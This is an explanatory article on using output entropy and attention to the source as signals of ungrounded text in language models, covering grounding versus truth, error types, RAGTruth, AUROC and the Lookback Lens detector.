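# Attention and output entropy as signals that a language model is inventing content

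## Attention, entropy and what it means for text to be grounded

A large language model that summarises a document or answers questions from a passage sometimes writes details that the text contradicts or does not contain. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) calls such an error a contextual hallucination when the right facts were in the model's input. The problem is most pressing in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input for it to answer from. Checking every answer by hand is slow, so researchers look for warning signs in numbers that the model already computes as it writes. Two are easy to obtain from any model whose internals are open. Attention to the source is how much weight the model gives the source at each word, and output entropy is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words.

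Take this short notice as a source:

> Harwick library will close on 3 May for roof repairs. It will reopen on 20 June. During the closure, the Mill Street branch will lend books on weekdays.

Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Harwick library will shut in early May for work on its roof. It will reopen on 20 June. The repairs will cost £40,000.

The opening two sentences are fine. The notice gives no cost, so the last one is unsupported.

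### Grounded is not the same as true

A text is grounded if it is supported by the source the model was meant to work from, whether or not it is true. Suppose the town council's accounts put the repairs at exactly £40,000. The sentence about their cost is then true but still unsupported, because nobody could confirm it from the notice. If the notice contains a misprint and the library in fact reopens on 27 June, "20 June" is false but grounded. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when its input puts Google's founding in 2001. The answer is correct but unfaithful to its source.

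*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses customer support to show why grounding matters as well as truth. Whether a subscription plan includes priority email help depends on the current policy document, and such details differ between plans and change over time, so an answer from a model's memory is of little use even when it happens to be right. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same strict standard in its dataset of the same name. The annotators marked details missing from the source as hallucinations, such as a local officer's name or an unprompted remark that a restaurant takes credit cards. They added an extra label to details that might be true so that other researchers could apply a looser rule.

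Some researchers prefer a looser rule. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is factual and better for it. In one of their examples, a news article about the contest for mayor of London never mentions the year, but the journalist's summary and a model's summary both correctly add "2016". *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that true additions can improve a summary. But over 90 per cent of the added material in the sample Maynez and colleagues collected was wrong, which weakens the case for relying on such additions. Those were small systems from 2020 and a current model would surely do better, but a reader who has only the source still cannot tell which additions are correct.

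### Why "copied or invented" is too coarse

A model can produce text without either copying it from the source or making it up, as the library notice shows.

| Case | Generated text | Key words from the source? | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct copying | "It will reopen on 20 June." | Yes | Yes |
| Copying from the wrong place | "It will reopen on 3 May." | Yes | No |
| Grounded paraphrase | "It will shut in early May for work on its roof." | Partly | Yes |
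| Unsupported text with new content | "The repairs will cost £40,000." | No | No |

Text is grounded when the source supports its claim, wherever the words came from. A test for copying would pass the incorrect "reopen on 3 May" and flag the correct "early May".

Models do make errors by copying from the wrong place in the source. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model answered that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. Every number in that answer appears in the source. Yu and colleagues describe a news item about an illness that affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. A model turned this into "100 passengers and 5 crew".

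It can be hard to separate paraphrase from hallucination. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader can infer from the document, as hallucination. This is sensible, but readers can disagree about what can be inferred. Yu and colleagues found a summary that kept its source's topic and most of its vocabulary but overstated its certainty. The source discussed, in conditional terms, whether a fraternity could sue a magazine for defamation, and the summary presented this tentative analysis as settled fact.

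Yu and colleagues re-examined part of the RAGTruth data and added 3,540 error spans that the original labels lacked. About 39 per cent were generalisations that went further than the source, 25 per cent were numerical or logical slips, and 18 per cent were inferences stated as fact. Only 8 per cent looked like interference from the model's prior knowledge, as when a plaintiff named "Joe Doe" became "John Doe". The sample leans towards subtle errors because it consists of errors that earlier annotators missed. The results still show that much unsupported text stays close to the source's wording, so a signal based on attention to the source might have trouble detecting it.

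### Errors that contradict and errors that add

Researchers also sort unsupported text by its relation to the source. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. "It will reopen on 3 May" is an intrinsic error, and the £40,000 is an extrinsic one. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the reference text. A correct answer that adds that the author "completed the manuscript in 1797" goes beyond the text, though the addition may well be true.

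The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted, which causes confusion. Maynez and colleagues, who introduced the terms for summaries, classified errors by where their material came from. An intrinsic error misuses terms from the document, as in "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from a summary of an article in which Khan is only a likely candidate. An extrinsic error ignores the document. This classification agrees with the contradict-or-add rule for most sentences, but not for "It will reopen on 12 July", which contradicts the notice using a date that isn't in it.

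HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, made a larger change to the definitions. It uses "intrinsic" for all content that the supplied input does not support, including additions, and "extrinsic" for content that conflicts with what the model should have learned in training. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt these definitions in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, and Hajji and colleagues follow a similar usage. A recent claim about detecting "extrinsic hallucinations" may therefore concern questions that come with no source at all. Contradiction and addition are the useful categories for grounding, because both describe ways that text can depart from its source.

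Additions are more common. Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge 2,500 pairs of articles and one-sentence summaries. They found hallucinations in more than 70 per cent of the model-written summaries and classed most of them as extrinsic. Niu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, most strongly in question answering.

### How a model picks the next token, and what entropy measures

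A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes the source, the instructions and its own output so far, and computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule then selects the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The new token joins the input and the process repeats.

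Output entropy summarises the shape of the probabilities at one such step:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose only four tokens can follow "It will reopen on", and "20" has probability 0.97 while the other three have 0.01 each. The leading token contributes −0.97 × ln 0.97, or about 0.03, and each of the others contributes −0.01 × ln 0.01, or about 0.046, for a total of about 0.17 nats. Now suppose four amounts are equally likely after "The repairs will cost £", at 0.25 each. The entropy is then ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four options. If one token had all the probability, the entropy would be zero.

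These figures fit the intuition that a model is confident when the source gives the answer and uncertain when it doesn't. But the entropy formula doesn't include the source, so the entropy would still be 0.17 if "3" had the 0.97 probability instead of "20".

Three other measures often appear under the same heading of uncertainty, and they are easy to mix up with entropy.

The probability of the chosen token describes only the token the model wrote. If sampling draws one of the 0.01 tokens in the example above, the chosen token is very improbable even though the entropy at that step is low. A token can also be among the most probable and still come from a high-entropy distribution, as Agnimo and colleagues note.

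Perplexity extends the chosen-token measure to a whole response. It averages the negative logarithm of each chosen token's probability and takes the exponential of the result. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is about 0.34 and the perplexity about 1.41. Averaging removes the effect of length, which would otherwise make every long response look uncertain, since the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and shrinks with each one. (LM-Polygraph, the software that Agnimo and colleagues used, reports the logarithm of perplexity under the name "perplexity". The ranking of responses stays the same.)

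Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over the meanings of a model's answers instead of their wordings. A model could split its probability between "20 June", "June 20th" and "the twentieth of June", which gives high entropy over tokens even though all three are the same date. The method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) samples several answers to the same prompt (ten, in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues), uses a second model to group the answers that imply one another, adds up the probability in each group, rescales the totals to sum to one, and computes the entropy over the groups. If all ten answers mean 20 June, the entropy is zero. If half the probability lies on 20 June and half on 3 May, it is ln 2, about 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues aim the method at what they call confabulations, answers that are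 both arbitrary and incorrect, which they describe as only a subset of hallucinations. The method misses an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then zero.

### What an attention head does

Each token position in the model has a running state, a long list of numbers that the layers update in turn. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network. At the position where the model is about to produce the next token, a head works as follows.

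1. It computes a query vector from the state at the current position, and a key vector from the state at every position up to and including the current one.
2. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score for each position, scales the scores and applies softmax. The results are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to one.
3. It computes a value vector for each position, which carries the content that the position has to offer, and adds these vectors together in proportion to their weights.
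4. It converts the sum to the format of the running state and adds it in.

After "It will reopen on", a head might place a weight of 0.8 on the token "20" in the notice. The head then adds mostly the content of that token's value vector to the running state. A large weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero would add almost nothing, which is one reason some researchers distrust the weights. Because the weights must sum to one, every head still attends to something when the model is about to write "£40,000", even though the notice doesn't mention a cost.

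The feed-forward layer then transforms the state at each position separately. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) describes these layers as the main store of parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. Patterns in the state act as keys, and each match adds the content stored under that key. The paper also identifies "copying heads", attention heads that tend to pass on a token's identity unchanged. This division of labour is a simplification, and the paper calls the scores it builds on it proxies, but attention is the only route by which the notice can influence the position being written, whereas the feed-forward layers can add "June" simply because libraries often reopen in June.

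What the model takes from the source and what it learned in training both end up in the same running state. The model turns the final state into next-token probabilities, which don't show which part came from the source and which from training. Attention and output entropy are two ways of trying to recover that information.

Attention to the source also varies by head, because each head produces its own weights at every token. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which many of these studies use, has 1,024 heads by Chuang and colleagues' count, and the 13-billion version has 1,600. Anyone who wants one warning signal has to choose some heads, average them all or train a classifier to combine them.

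### How researchers score a detector: AUROC and RAGTruth

A detector gives each piece of text a score that should be higher for unsupported text. Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported example scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three unsupported sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two grounded ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the unsupported sentence scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

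Many of the tests use RAGTruth, a dataset for which Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts, each with its source material, to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The prompts cover question answering from web passages, news summaries, and short descriptions of restaurants and nightlife venues from structured data and customer reviews. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not support, and rated each error as evident or subtle. Two people labelled each of the 17,790 responses independently. They agreed on 91.8 per cent of responses and 78.8 per cent of spans, and a third review dealt with large differences. Overall, 43 per cent of the responses contained at least one error. The rate was 29 per cent for question answering and 69 per cent for the business descriptions. The 69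 per cent includes cases where a model read an empty data field as "no", which the annotators chose to count as an error.

Error rates also differ widely between models, which affects how often a detector's alarms are correct but isn't reflected in AUROC. Mistral 7B made errors in 1,953 of its 2,965 responses and GPT-4 in 406. If a detector caught 80 per cent of unsupported responses and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of grounded ones from either model, about 89 per cent of its alarms would be correct on Mistral and 39 per cent on GPT-4, even though it separated the two classes equally well for both.

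*CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to test a detector token by token, which explains why its question-answering portion is still in use even though its models date from 2023. *LUMINA* (2025) uses a later extension with annotated responses from Llama 3 8B, which is still a small and fairly old model. The labels are also limited because each model answered each prompt only once, with random sampling, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out. A response labelled as faulty may therefore be one that the model would rarely produce again.

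Missing labels are a bigger worry. Yu and colleagues report that when a second team re-annotated 408 responses, the number of marked error spans rose from 86 to 865. Their own review of the 2,675 responses in their evaluation set found at least one error in 676 that previously had none marked. In that review, two of the researchers settled by hand the cases where a language model disagreed with the old labels. Some of the increase may come from a stricter standard rather than oversight. Either way, a detector that correctly flags an unmarked error is penalised under the original labels. People also find the task hard. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark with sentence-level labels, reports that individual annotators reached only about 77 per cent accuracy after two rounds of training, and 89 per cent where two of them agreed.

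### Four views of the signals

On the simplest view, high entropy is a sign of invented text, because probability is concentrated when the source makes the next token clear and spread out when the source has a gap. Chuang and colleagues look at attention instead, and expect text to be grounded when the attention heads give much of their weight to the source as the model writes. Sceptics hold that attention weights show where a head gathered information, which may not be what determined the output. Others think the only way to settle the question is to remove or change the source and see whether the model's probabilities change.

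## The view that high entropy marks invented text

The case for treating high entropy as a warning rests on the contrast in the library example, where the notice gives the reopening date but not the cost of the repairs. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) argue that strong constraints from the context concentrate probability on a few tokens. They expect these constraints to weaken during hallucination, which raises entropy. Token entropy also takes less computation than semantic entropy, because it needs a single pass through the model rather than several sampled answers.

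Much of the evidence comes from systems developed between 2017 and 2023, which are far weaker than today's models. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still build on this evidence.

### Models with an explicit copy switch

Today's models have no separate operation for copying, but an older design did. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a summariser called a pointer-generator network, which computes two distributions over the next word. One covers the model's vocabulary. The other covers the words of the source and is simply the attention weights, read as probabilities of copying. A switch value between 0 and 1, called p_gen, mixes the two:

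P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × P_copy(w)

If p_gen is 0.2, "roof" has a probability of 0.05 in the vocabulary distribution, and its occurrences in the source receive 0.6 of the attention, then its final probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.49.

See and colleagues trained the network on CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM), news articles paired with summaries of several sentences. The network mostly copied from the articles. At test time p_gen averaged 0.17, and 35 per cent of its summary sentences were copied whole from the article. They reported that p_gen was highest "at times of uncertainty", such as the beginning of a sentence or the join between two copied fragments.

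Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, computed the entropy of the vocabulary and copy distributions separately, on CNN/DM and on XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. As the entropy of the vocabulary distribution rose, p_gen tended to fall (correlations of −0.47 on CNN/DM and −0.55 on XSum). As the entropy of the copy distribution rose, p_gen tended to rise (0.12 and 0.54). The switch therefore tended to give more weight to the more concentrated distribution. Sentence endings such as full stops made up 5 per cent of the CNN/DM tokens but 22 per cent of the total p_gen, and the model usually predicted them with high confidence. So even in this network, generating a word instead of copying it did not imply high entropy.

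Wilber and colleagues also forced the CNN/DM model to generate more words and copy fewer by raising the minimum value of p_gen. One article described a 20-year-old footballer with six goals that season. With the minimum at 0.75, the summary gave him six goals in one sentence and three in the next. With copying switched off, the summary gave his age as 19 and opened with an invented match between the two Manchester clubs. Copying clearly protected this network against unsupported text, but these examples don't show whether entropy reveals copying.

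### Entropy of copied and new word pairs

The claim that low entropy accompanies copying in transformer models goes back to *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020). Xu and colleagues studied versions of PEGASUS and BART, two leading summarisers of the time, trained on CNN/DM and on XSum. Neither model has a copy switch, so they used a proxy. A step counts as copying if the two most recent words of the summary also appear side by side in the article, and as new text otherwise.

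They took 10,000 generation steps from each trained model. At each step they kept only the most probable tokens that together account for 95 per cent of the probability, rescaled these to sum to one and computed the entropy. Dropping the rest makes the two models easier to compare, because PEGASUS has about 96,000 tokens in its vocabulary and BART about 50,000, and a long tail of very unlikely tokens adds to entropy. The resulting figures are therefore not comparable with entropies over a full vocabulary.

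| Dataset | Median entropy, word pair in the article | Median entropy, word pair not in the article | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 0.95 | 2.27 | 1.32 |
| XSum | 1.20 | 1.75 | 0.55 |

A model that chooses evenly among e^H tokens has an entropy of H nats. The medians therefore correspond to about 2.6 equally likely options for copied pairs and 9.7 for new ones on CNN/DM, and to 3.3 and 5.8 on XSum.

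The gap is narrower on XSum mainly because its summaries combine and rephrase details from across the article, so a model trained on them routinely writes new wording, sometimes with low entropy. CNN/DM summaries consist largely of lightly trimmed stretches of the article, so new wording is unusual for a model trained on them. Word pairs shared with the article are probably also a weaker sign of copying on XSum, since a pair such as "in the" will appear in most articles whether or not the model took it from there. Wilber and colleagues likewise found the XSum result harder to interpret without an explicit switch, and their own network copied little on XSum beyond names and quotations.

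In both models, entropy was also highest at the start of a sentence and lowest at the end. On CNN/DM it fell below 2 after the first fifth of the sentence, whereas on XSum it dropped considerably only after four-fifths. Xu and colleagues suggest that a CNN/DM model makes a few high-entropy choices about which article sentence to use and then copies it with low entropy. Entropy also tended to rise at the boundary between phrases and stay low within them. For example, the three words in "16 felony counts" had entropies of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.01.

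Xu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in attention. They added up the attention on each source token over all heads and layers, discarded the 5 per cent of tokens that drew attention at the most steps, and computed the entropy of the rest. Attention was most concentrated when output entropy was below 0.5. Above about 1.5, attention stopped spreading as output entropy rose, except for BART on CNN/DM. At low output entropy, much of the attention went to places where the article contained the word the model had just written or was about to write. We would expect this if the model finds "New" in the article and copies the "York" that follows. Xu and colleagues think the spread of attention probably doesn't cause the low output entropy, but they didn't alter the model to test this.

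None of this measures whether the source supports the text. A word pair that is absent from the source can still be supported by it. For example, See and colleagues' network wrote that Andy Murray "defeated" Dominic Thiem, a result the article reported in different words. Copied pairs can also combine into an erroneous sentence, such as "It will reopen on 3 May". Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in most summaries on XSum. Yet new wording had lower median entropy on XSum than on CNN/DM, which is a reason for caution about treating high entropy as a sign of invention.

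*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) proposes making models reuse the source's wording, arguing that this limits the choice to tokens in the source, lowers entropy and leaves less room for parametric knowledge. Limiting the choice may well help, but it doesn't necessarily lower entropy. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a word outside the source and 0.05 to each of two words inside it, for an entropy of about 0.39 nats. Removing the outside word and rescaling gives the other two 0.5 each and raises the entropy to 0.69 nats.

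### Suitable and unsuitable alternatives

A model can be uncertain because there are several good ways to continue or because it is giving weight to bad ones. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, put this into the entropy formula. At each step they divide the vocabulary into tokens that suit the input and tokens that would state something false about it, and split the sum accordingly:

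H = −Σ(suitable) p log p − Σ(unsuitable) p log p

Two small distributions show why the total is not enough. Each has three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Probability | Contribution to entropy | After "The library will" | After "It will reopen on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | "close" (suitable) | "20" (suitable) |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | "shut" (suitable) | "3" (unsuitable) |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | "reopen" (suitable) | "12" (unsuitable) |

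The total entropy is 1.03 nats after both "The library will" and "It will reopen on". In the first case, all of it comes from suitable tokens, so sampling always picks a suitable token. In the second, unsuitable tokens contribute 0.68 nats, and sampling produces a wrong date half the time.

Xiao and Wang note that the chance of hallucination can be near zero only if the part of the entropy that comes from unsuitable tokens is also near zero. That part can be near zero even when hallucination is likely, because a single wrong token with probability 0.99 contributes only about 0.01. The split is also hard to use in practice, because anyone who could sort the vocabulary into suitable and unsuitable tokens would already know whether the chosen token was wrong.

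Xiao and Wang therefore tested a division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which needs no such knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when several wordings are equally good, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. They trained five copies of each model and took the average entropy of the individual copies as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the entropy of the copies' averaged prediction minus the aleatoric part. In their illustration with three copies and three tokens, the averaged prediction is an even three-way split, with entropy 1.10. This can happen because every copy splits its probability evenly, which makes the epistemic part zero, or because each copy gives 0.98 to a different token. In the second case, the copies' average entropy is only 0.11, so the epistemic part is 0.99.

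The first experiments tested four image captioning models, which named objects that were not in the image more often as entropy rose. Xiao and Wang checked actions by hand in 400 captions per model and found the same pattern. In the transformer model, 3 per cent of the verbs were wrong at entropies up to 0.8 and 44 per cent at entropies above 4. Across the four models, the correlation with hallucination was between 0.27 and 0.36 for epistemic uncertainty and between 0.13 and 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. Both correlations are weak, although the epistemic one was stronger in every model.

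A second test used a model that writes a sentence from a Wikipedia table. Xiao and Wang compared the 5 per cent of sentences with the highest average entropy, the middle 5 per cent and the lowest 5 per cent. Annotators judged 41 per cent of the high-entropy sentences faithful to the table, compared with 79 per cent of the middle group and 99 per cent of the low-entropy group. But only 46 per cent of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, while all of the low-entropy ones were. Some of the difference in faithfulness may therefore come from a weak model failing to write coherent sentences, which is less of a concern with current models.

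Xiao and Wang also had the models subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each candidate word's score. In one captioning model, the strongest epistemic penalty cut the hallucination rate from 5.5 to 3.6 per cent, but the captions mentioned 11 per cent fewer objects. A strong aleatoric penalty made 28 per cent of the captions generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". On the table task, a moderate epistemic penalty raised faithfulness from 79 to 84 per cent but lowered fluency from 92 to 83. Lowering entropy can therefore reduce errors by removing content. Xiao and Wang also warn that a very confident model can still hallucinate.

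Later researchers have kept the distinction and looked for ways to draw it with less computation. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), which addresses question answering from a supplied context, compares the model with an ideal one that has nothing left to learn. It treats the ideal model's entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the actual model's distance from the ideal as epistemic uncertainty. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) argues, as the two distributions above illustrate, that plain entropy cannot separate harmless variety from missing knowledge because it ignores what the tokens mean. It proposes accounting for how the meanings of candidate tokens are related, so that "close" and "shut" need not count as disagreement.

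### Where unsupported text begins

The evidence for entropy is stronger at the first token of an unsupported passage. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) measured models' entropy on 500 XSum summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported words. For a transformer trained from scratch, entropy averaged 4.20 at the first unsupported token and 3.69 at supported ones. For BART, the averages were 3.12 and 2.39. These gaps are many times the standard errors. However, the summaries were the human-written references, so the figures describe the models' uncertainty where a journalist went beyond the article. The models' uncertainty may be different when they invent something themselves.

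Their explanation is that an uncertain model falls back on words that were frequent in training. Their remedy acts only when entropy reaches a threshold τ. Below it, the model scores each token by its log-probability as usual. At or above it, the score becomes

log p(token | source, summary so far) − λ log p(token | summary so far)

The subtracted term comes from a second model that does not see the source, and λ sets its weight. Subtracting it lowers the scores of tokens that would be likely whatever the source contained, relative to tokens that the source makes more likely. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the source.

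Suppose the summary so far is "Harwick library will shut for". The summariser gives "Christmas" a probability of 0.30 and "roof" 0.25, and spreads the rest over hundreds of other tokens, so entropy is above the threshold. The second model gives "Christmas" 0.40 and "roof" 0.01. Ordinary scoring picks "Christmas", which scores −1.20, over "roof", which scores −1.39. With λ at 0.131, the value van der Poel and colleagues chose for their transformer, "Christmas" scores −1.08 and "roof" scores −0.78, so "roof" is picked instead.

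The gains were small and mixed. An automatic factuality measure trained for XSum rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, but another measure, trained on CNN/DM, fell for both. In the paper's printed example, the transformer's original summary describes a driver jailed over the death of one man, which is roughly right, but the revised summary has the driver killing a couple. The researchers tuned λ and τ partly on the same 500 annotated summaries that they used to test how the method scores unsupported tokens, and they ran no human evaluation. Later work uses the method mainly as a point of comparison. *SCOPE* (2025), for example, tunes it for Llama 2 and Mistral models on seven datasets, with thresholds between 3.25 and 3.75.

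Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, found a similar onset effect in the probability of the chosen token. They ran Flan-T5 XL, a Google model, on annotated summaries written by older systems. The average probability was about 0.2 where an unsupported span began and 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens, with a wide spread. In their example, the text is about living with a dog. After writing "I live in", a model must name a place, but the text gives none, so no continuation is very likely.

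Their method flags a token whose probability is below a threshold, deletes it and tries another. If no alternative passes, it backtracks further, for example replacing "I live in" with "I live with my dog". When the model always takes its most probable token, a low probability implies high entropy. If even that token has a probability below 0.2, the entropy must be above ln 5, or 1.61 nats. This doesn't hold under random sampling, because the model can draw an unlikely token from a low-entropy distribution. With Flan-T5, backtracking raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of support by the source, from 0.77 to 0.82 on one news dataset. With LLaMA, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.72 on the same dataset, and the gains on two others were smaller.

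The best modern evidence on onset comes from *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025). The paper recomputed next-token scores for the RAGTruth responses using the models that had written them, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Entropy separated the first token of an unsupported span from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens in the span the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. This is because the start of a span makes the rest easier to predict. When a model writes "£40,000", the choice of amount is uncertain, but the zeros are predictable after "40". Median span lengths were six to eight tokens, so entropy barely distinguishes most unsupported tokens from supported ones.

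Even the 0.8 should be read with caution, because it varied greatly from one response to another. Xu and colleagues' finding about phrase boundaries also suggests another explanation for part of it, because an invented detail often begins a new phrase, where entropy tends to be high anyway. Snel and Oh checked that supported text does not show the same pattern by position in the response, but they did not compare unsupported spans with supported phrases that begin at similar boundaries.

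Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, uses the onset effect to find the rest of the span. In RAGTruth, a token that follows an unsupported one is also unsupported about 90 per cent of the time, while a token that follows a supported one starts an unsupported span only 0.6 per cent of the time. A detector that reads the whole sequence can therefore use signs that a span has started to help identify the unsupported tokens that follow. Itkin's detector combines entropy values from TinyLlama, a small outside model, with other features of the text. This makes the method usable on closed models, but the entropy measures how predictable the text is to TinyLlama, not how uncertain the model that wrote it was.

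### From token entropy to a score for an answer

If only a few tokens signal invented content, averaging entropy over a whole answer will hide the signal. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) points out that stop words and formatting are highly predictable and pull the average down, so it focuses on the most uncertain tokens.

Villani and colleagues score an answer by combining its mean and maximum token entropy. They first collect the token entropies from answers known to be free of hallucination. They then find the share of these reference entropies at or below the new answer's mean, and the share at or below its maximum. The score is the square root of the product of the two shares, and they treat a higher score as a stronger sign of hallucination. If the mean is at the 80th percentile and the maximum at the 95th, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95),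 or about 0.87.

Villani and colleagues' proof that the test becomes reliable as answers grow longer assumes that the token entropies in a sound answer are independent draws from one distribution. They accept that this is only approximately true, and Xu and colleagues observed one departure from it, a fall in entropy over the course of a sentence. Under this assumption, the maximum entropy is also of limited use in long answers, because the largest of 100 independent draws is on average at about the 99th percentile. A long answer will therefore tend to contain an extreme value even when nothing is wrong, so the test has to rely mostly on the mean. Villani and colleagues tested the score on eight question-answering datasets, ranging from reading comprehension to trivia and school arithmetic, so their results combine departures from a source text with wrong answers to questions that came without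 one.

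## The view that attention to the source marks grounded text

Unlike output entropy, attention weights show how much the model attends to the source. If the heads give the library notice almost no weight while the model writes "£40,000", the notice can have influenced that amount only indirectly, through information the model took from it at earlier positions.

The argument also depends on the model's own text, which competes with the source for attention. The words "The repairs will cost £" are enough to predict some amount of money, whatever the notice contains. A model that drifts from its source should therefore attend less to the source and more to what it has just written. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring models through their attention maps, describes a token written while the model attends mainly to its earlier response as more likely to be a hallucination.

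### How Lookback Lens works

Chuang and colleagues built a detector on this idea. For each token the model writes, the detector does the following.

1. For each head, it averages the attention weights on the source tokens.
2. It averages the same head's weights on the tokens generated so far.
3. It computes the head's lookback ratio, A(source) / (A(source) + A(generated)), where each A is one of these averages.
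4. It lists the ratios of all the heads, which gives 1,024 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

To score a span of text, the detector averages these lists over the tokens in the span and passes the result to a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each head's average ratio by a learned weight, then adds the products and a constant to get z. The probability that the span is grounded is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

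A ratio of 0.5 means that the head gives an average source token as much weight as an average generated token. The classifier's only inputs are these ratios.

### The ratio depends on length

Averaging per token stops a source from dominating the ratio just because it is long, but it also makes the ratio depend on how much the model has already written. Suppose a head always gives 0.8 of its attention to a source of 100 tokens and 0.2 to the generated text.

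| Generated tokens so far | Average weight per source token | Average weight per generated token | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.80 |

The head divides its attention the same way throughout, but its ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.80. With a 1,000-token source, the ratio after 10 generated tokens would be only 0.04.

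A classifier trained on the data that Chuang and colleagues used could learn something about position and length along with grounding. Their unsupported spans are the marked phrases, while their grounded spans are whole error-free responses and the text before the first error or after the last one. The two groups probably differ in length, and perhaps in where they fall in the response.

### Detecting unsupported text across tasks

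To get training data, Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN/DM articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with a document containing the answer, placed between two irrelevant ones. GPT-4o, a stronger model, then marked the unsupported phrases in each response. They told it to count anything missing from the document as false and to ignore outside knowledge, so the labels show whether the source supports each phrase. GPT-4o found no unsupported phrases in only 49.6 per cent of the summaries and 67.8 per cent of the answers.

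Human reviewers accepted GPT-4o's verdict on 97 per cent of 70 summaries and 94 per cent of 50 answers. The summary reviewers saw the verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have raised the agreement.

The researchers did not use an existing dataset that pairs human-written responses with errors GPT-3.5 wrote on request, because a classifier trained on it might learn to distinguish human text from GPT-3.5 text instead of detecting errors. They also expected attention weights to be more informative when the text came from the model whose attention was being measured.

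The table gives the AUROC for three detectors. Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier, which takes the model's internal state at one layer as input, were each trained on one task and tested on the other. The entailment model is a separate text classifier that had already been trained on about 731,000 examples.

| Detector | Summaries, marked spans | Answers, marked spans | Summaries, 8-token windows | Answers, 8-token windows |
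|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The results on marked spans are good, but they depend on the response already being cut into purely grounded and purely unsupported pieces, which nobody can do in practice without knowing where the errors are. A more realistic test uses every run of eight tokens as a window. A window counts as unsupported if it overlaps a marked phrase by even one token, so its other seven tokens may be grounded. On these windows, Lookback Lens reached only about 0.66.

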